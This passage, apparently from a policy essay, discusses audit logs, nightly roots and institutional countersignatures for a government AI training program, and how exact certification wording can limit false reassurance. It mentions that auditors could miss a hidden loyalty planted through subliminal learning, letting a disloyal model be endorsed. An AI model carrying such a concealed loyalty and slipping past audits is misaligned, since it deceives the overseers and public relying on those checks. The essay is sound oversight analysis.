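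Most of this delay comes from waiting for permission rather than from keeping records. A board that has to approve each stage by a large majority can delay a program for weeks. A nightly root delays nothing, because training continues whether or not anyone has looked at the root. The methods that slow training considerably, such as exactly reproducible arithmetic, are ways to test a record. A government in a hurry could leave them out and still preserve its data and checkpoints, but it could not skip the records and create them later. Harris and Harris themselves argue that a project has to build in its checks before it needs them, and that believable democratic oversight would help the United States win allies. In a footnote, they list "digital chains of custody" among the controls such a project will obviously need.

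The risk of false reassurance is harder to address. Once an auditor, a court and an inspector general have all countersigned the log, officials will be tempted to call the model independently verified, even though two of the three have never seen any documents. Banerjee notes that auditors with full access to the training logs might still miss a loyalty passed on through subliminal learning. A respected institution could therefore endorse a disloyal model and make people less suspicious of it than if there were no record.

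Part of the remedy is to set the exact wording of what each institution certifies. A holder of roots could state that it received a root on each of 100 nights and that each root extended the previous one, and the law could forbid the program to describe this as approval of the model. An inspector who had opened 50 entries could report that number, along with how many others she had requested but not received. These statements will sound disappointing next to a minister's assurance that the model is safe, and some people will probably still take them to mean that it is.
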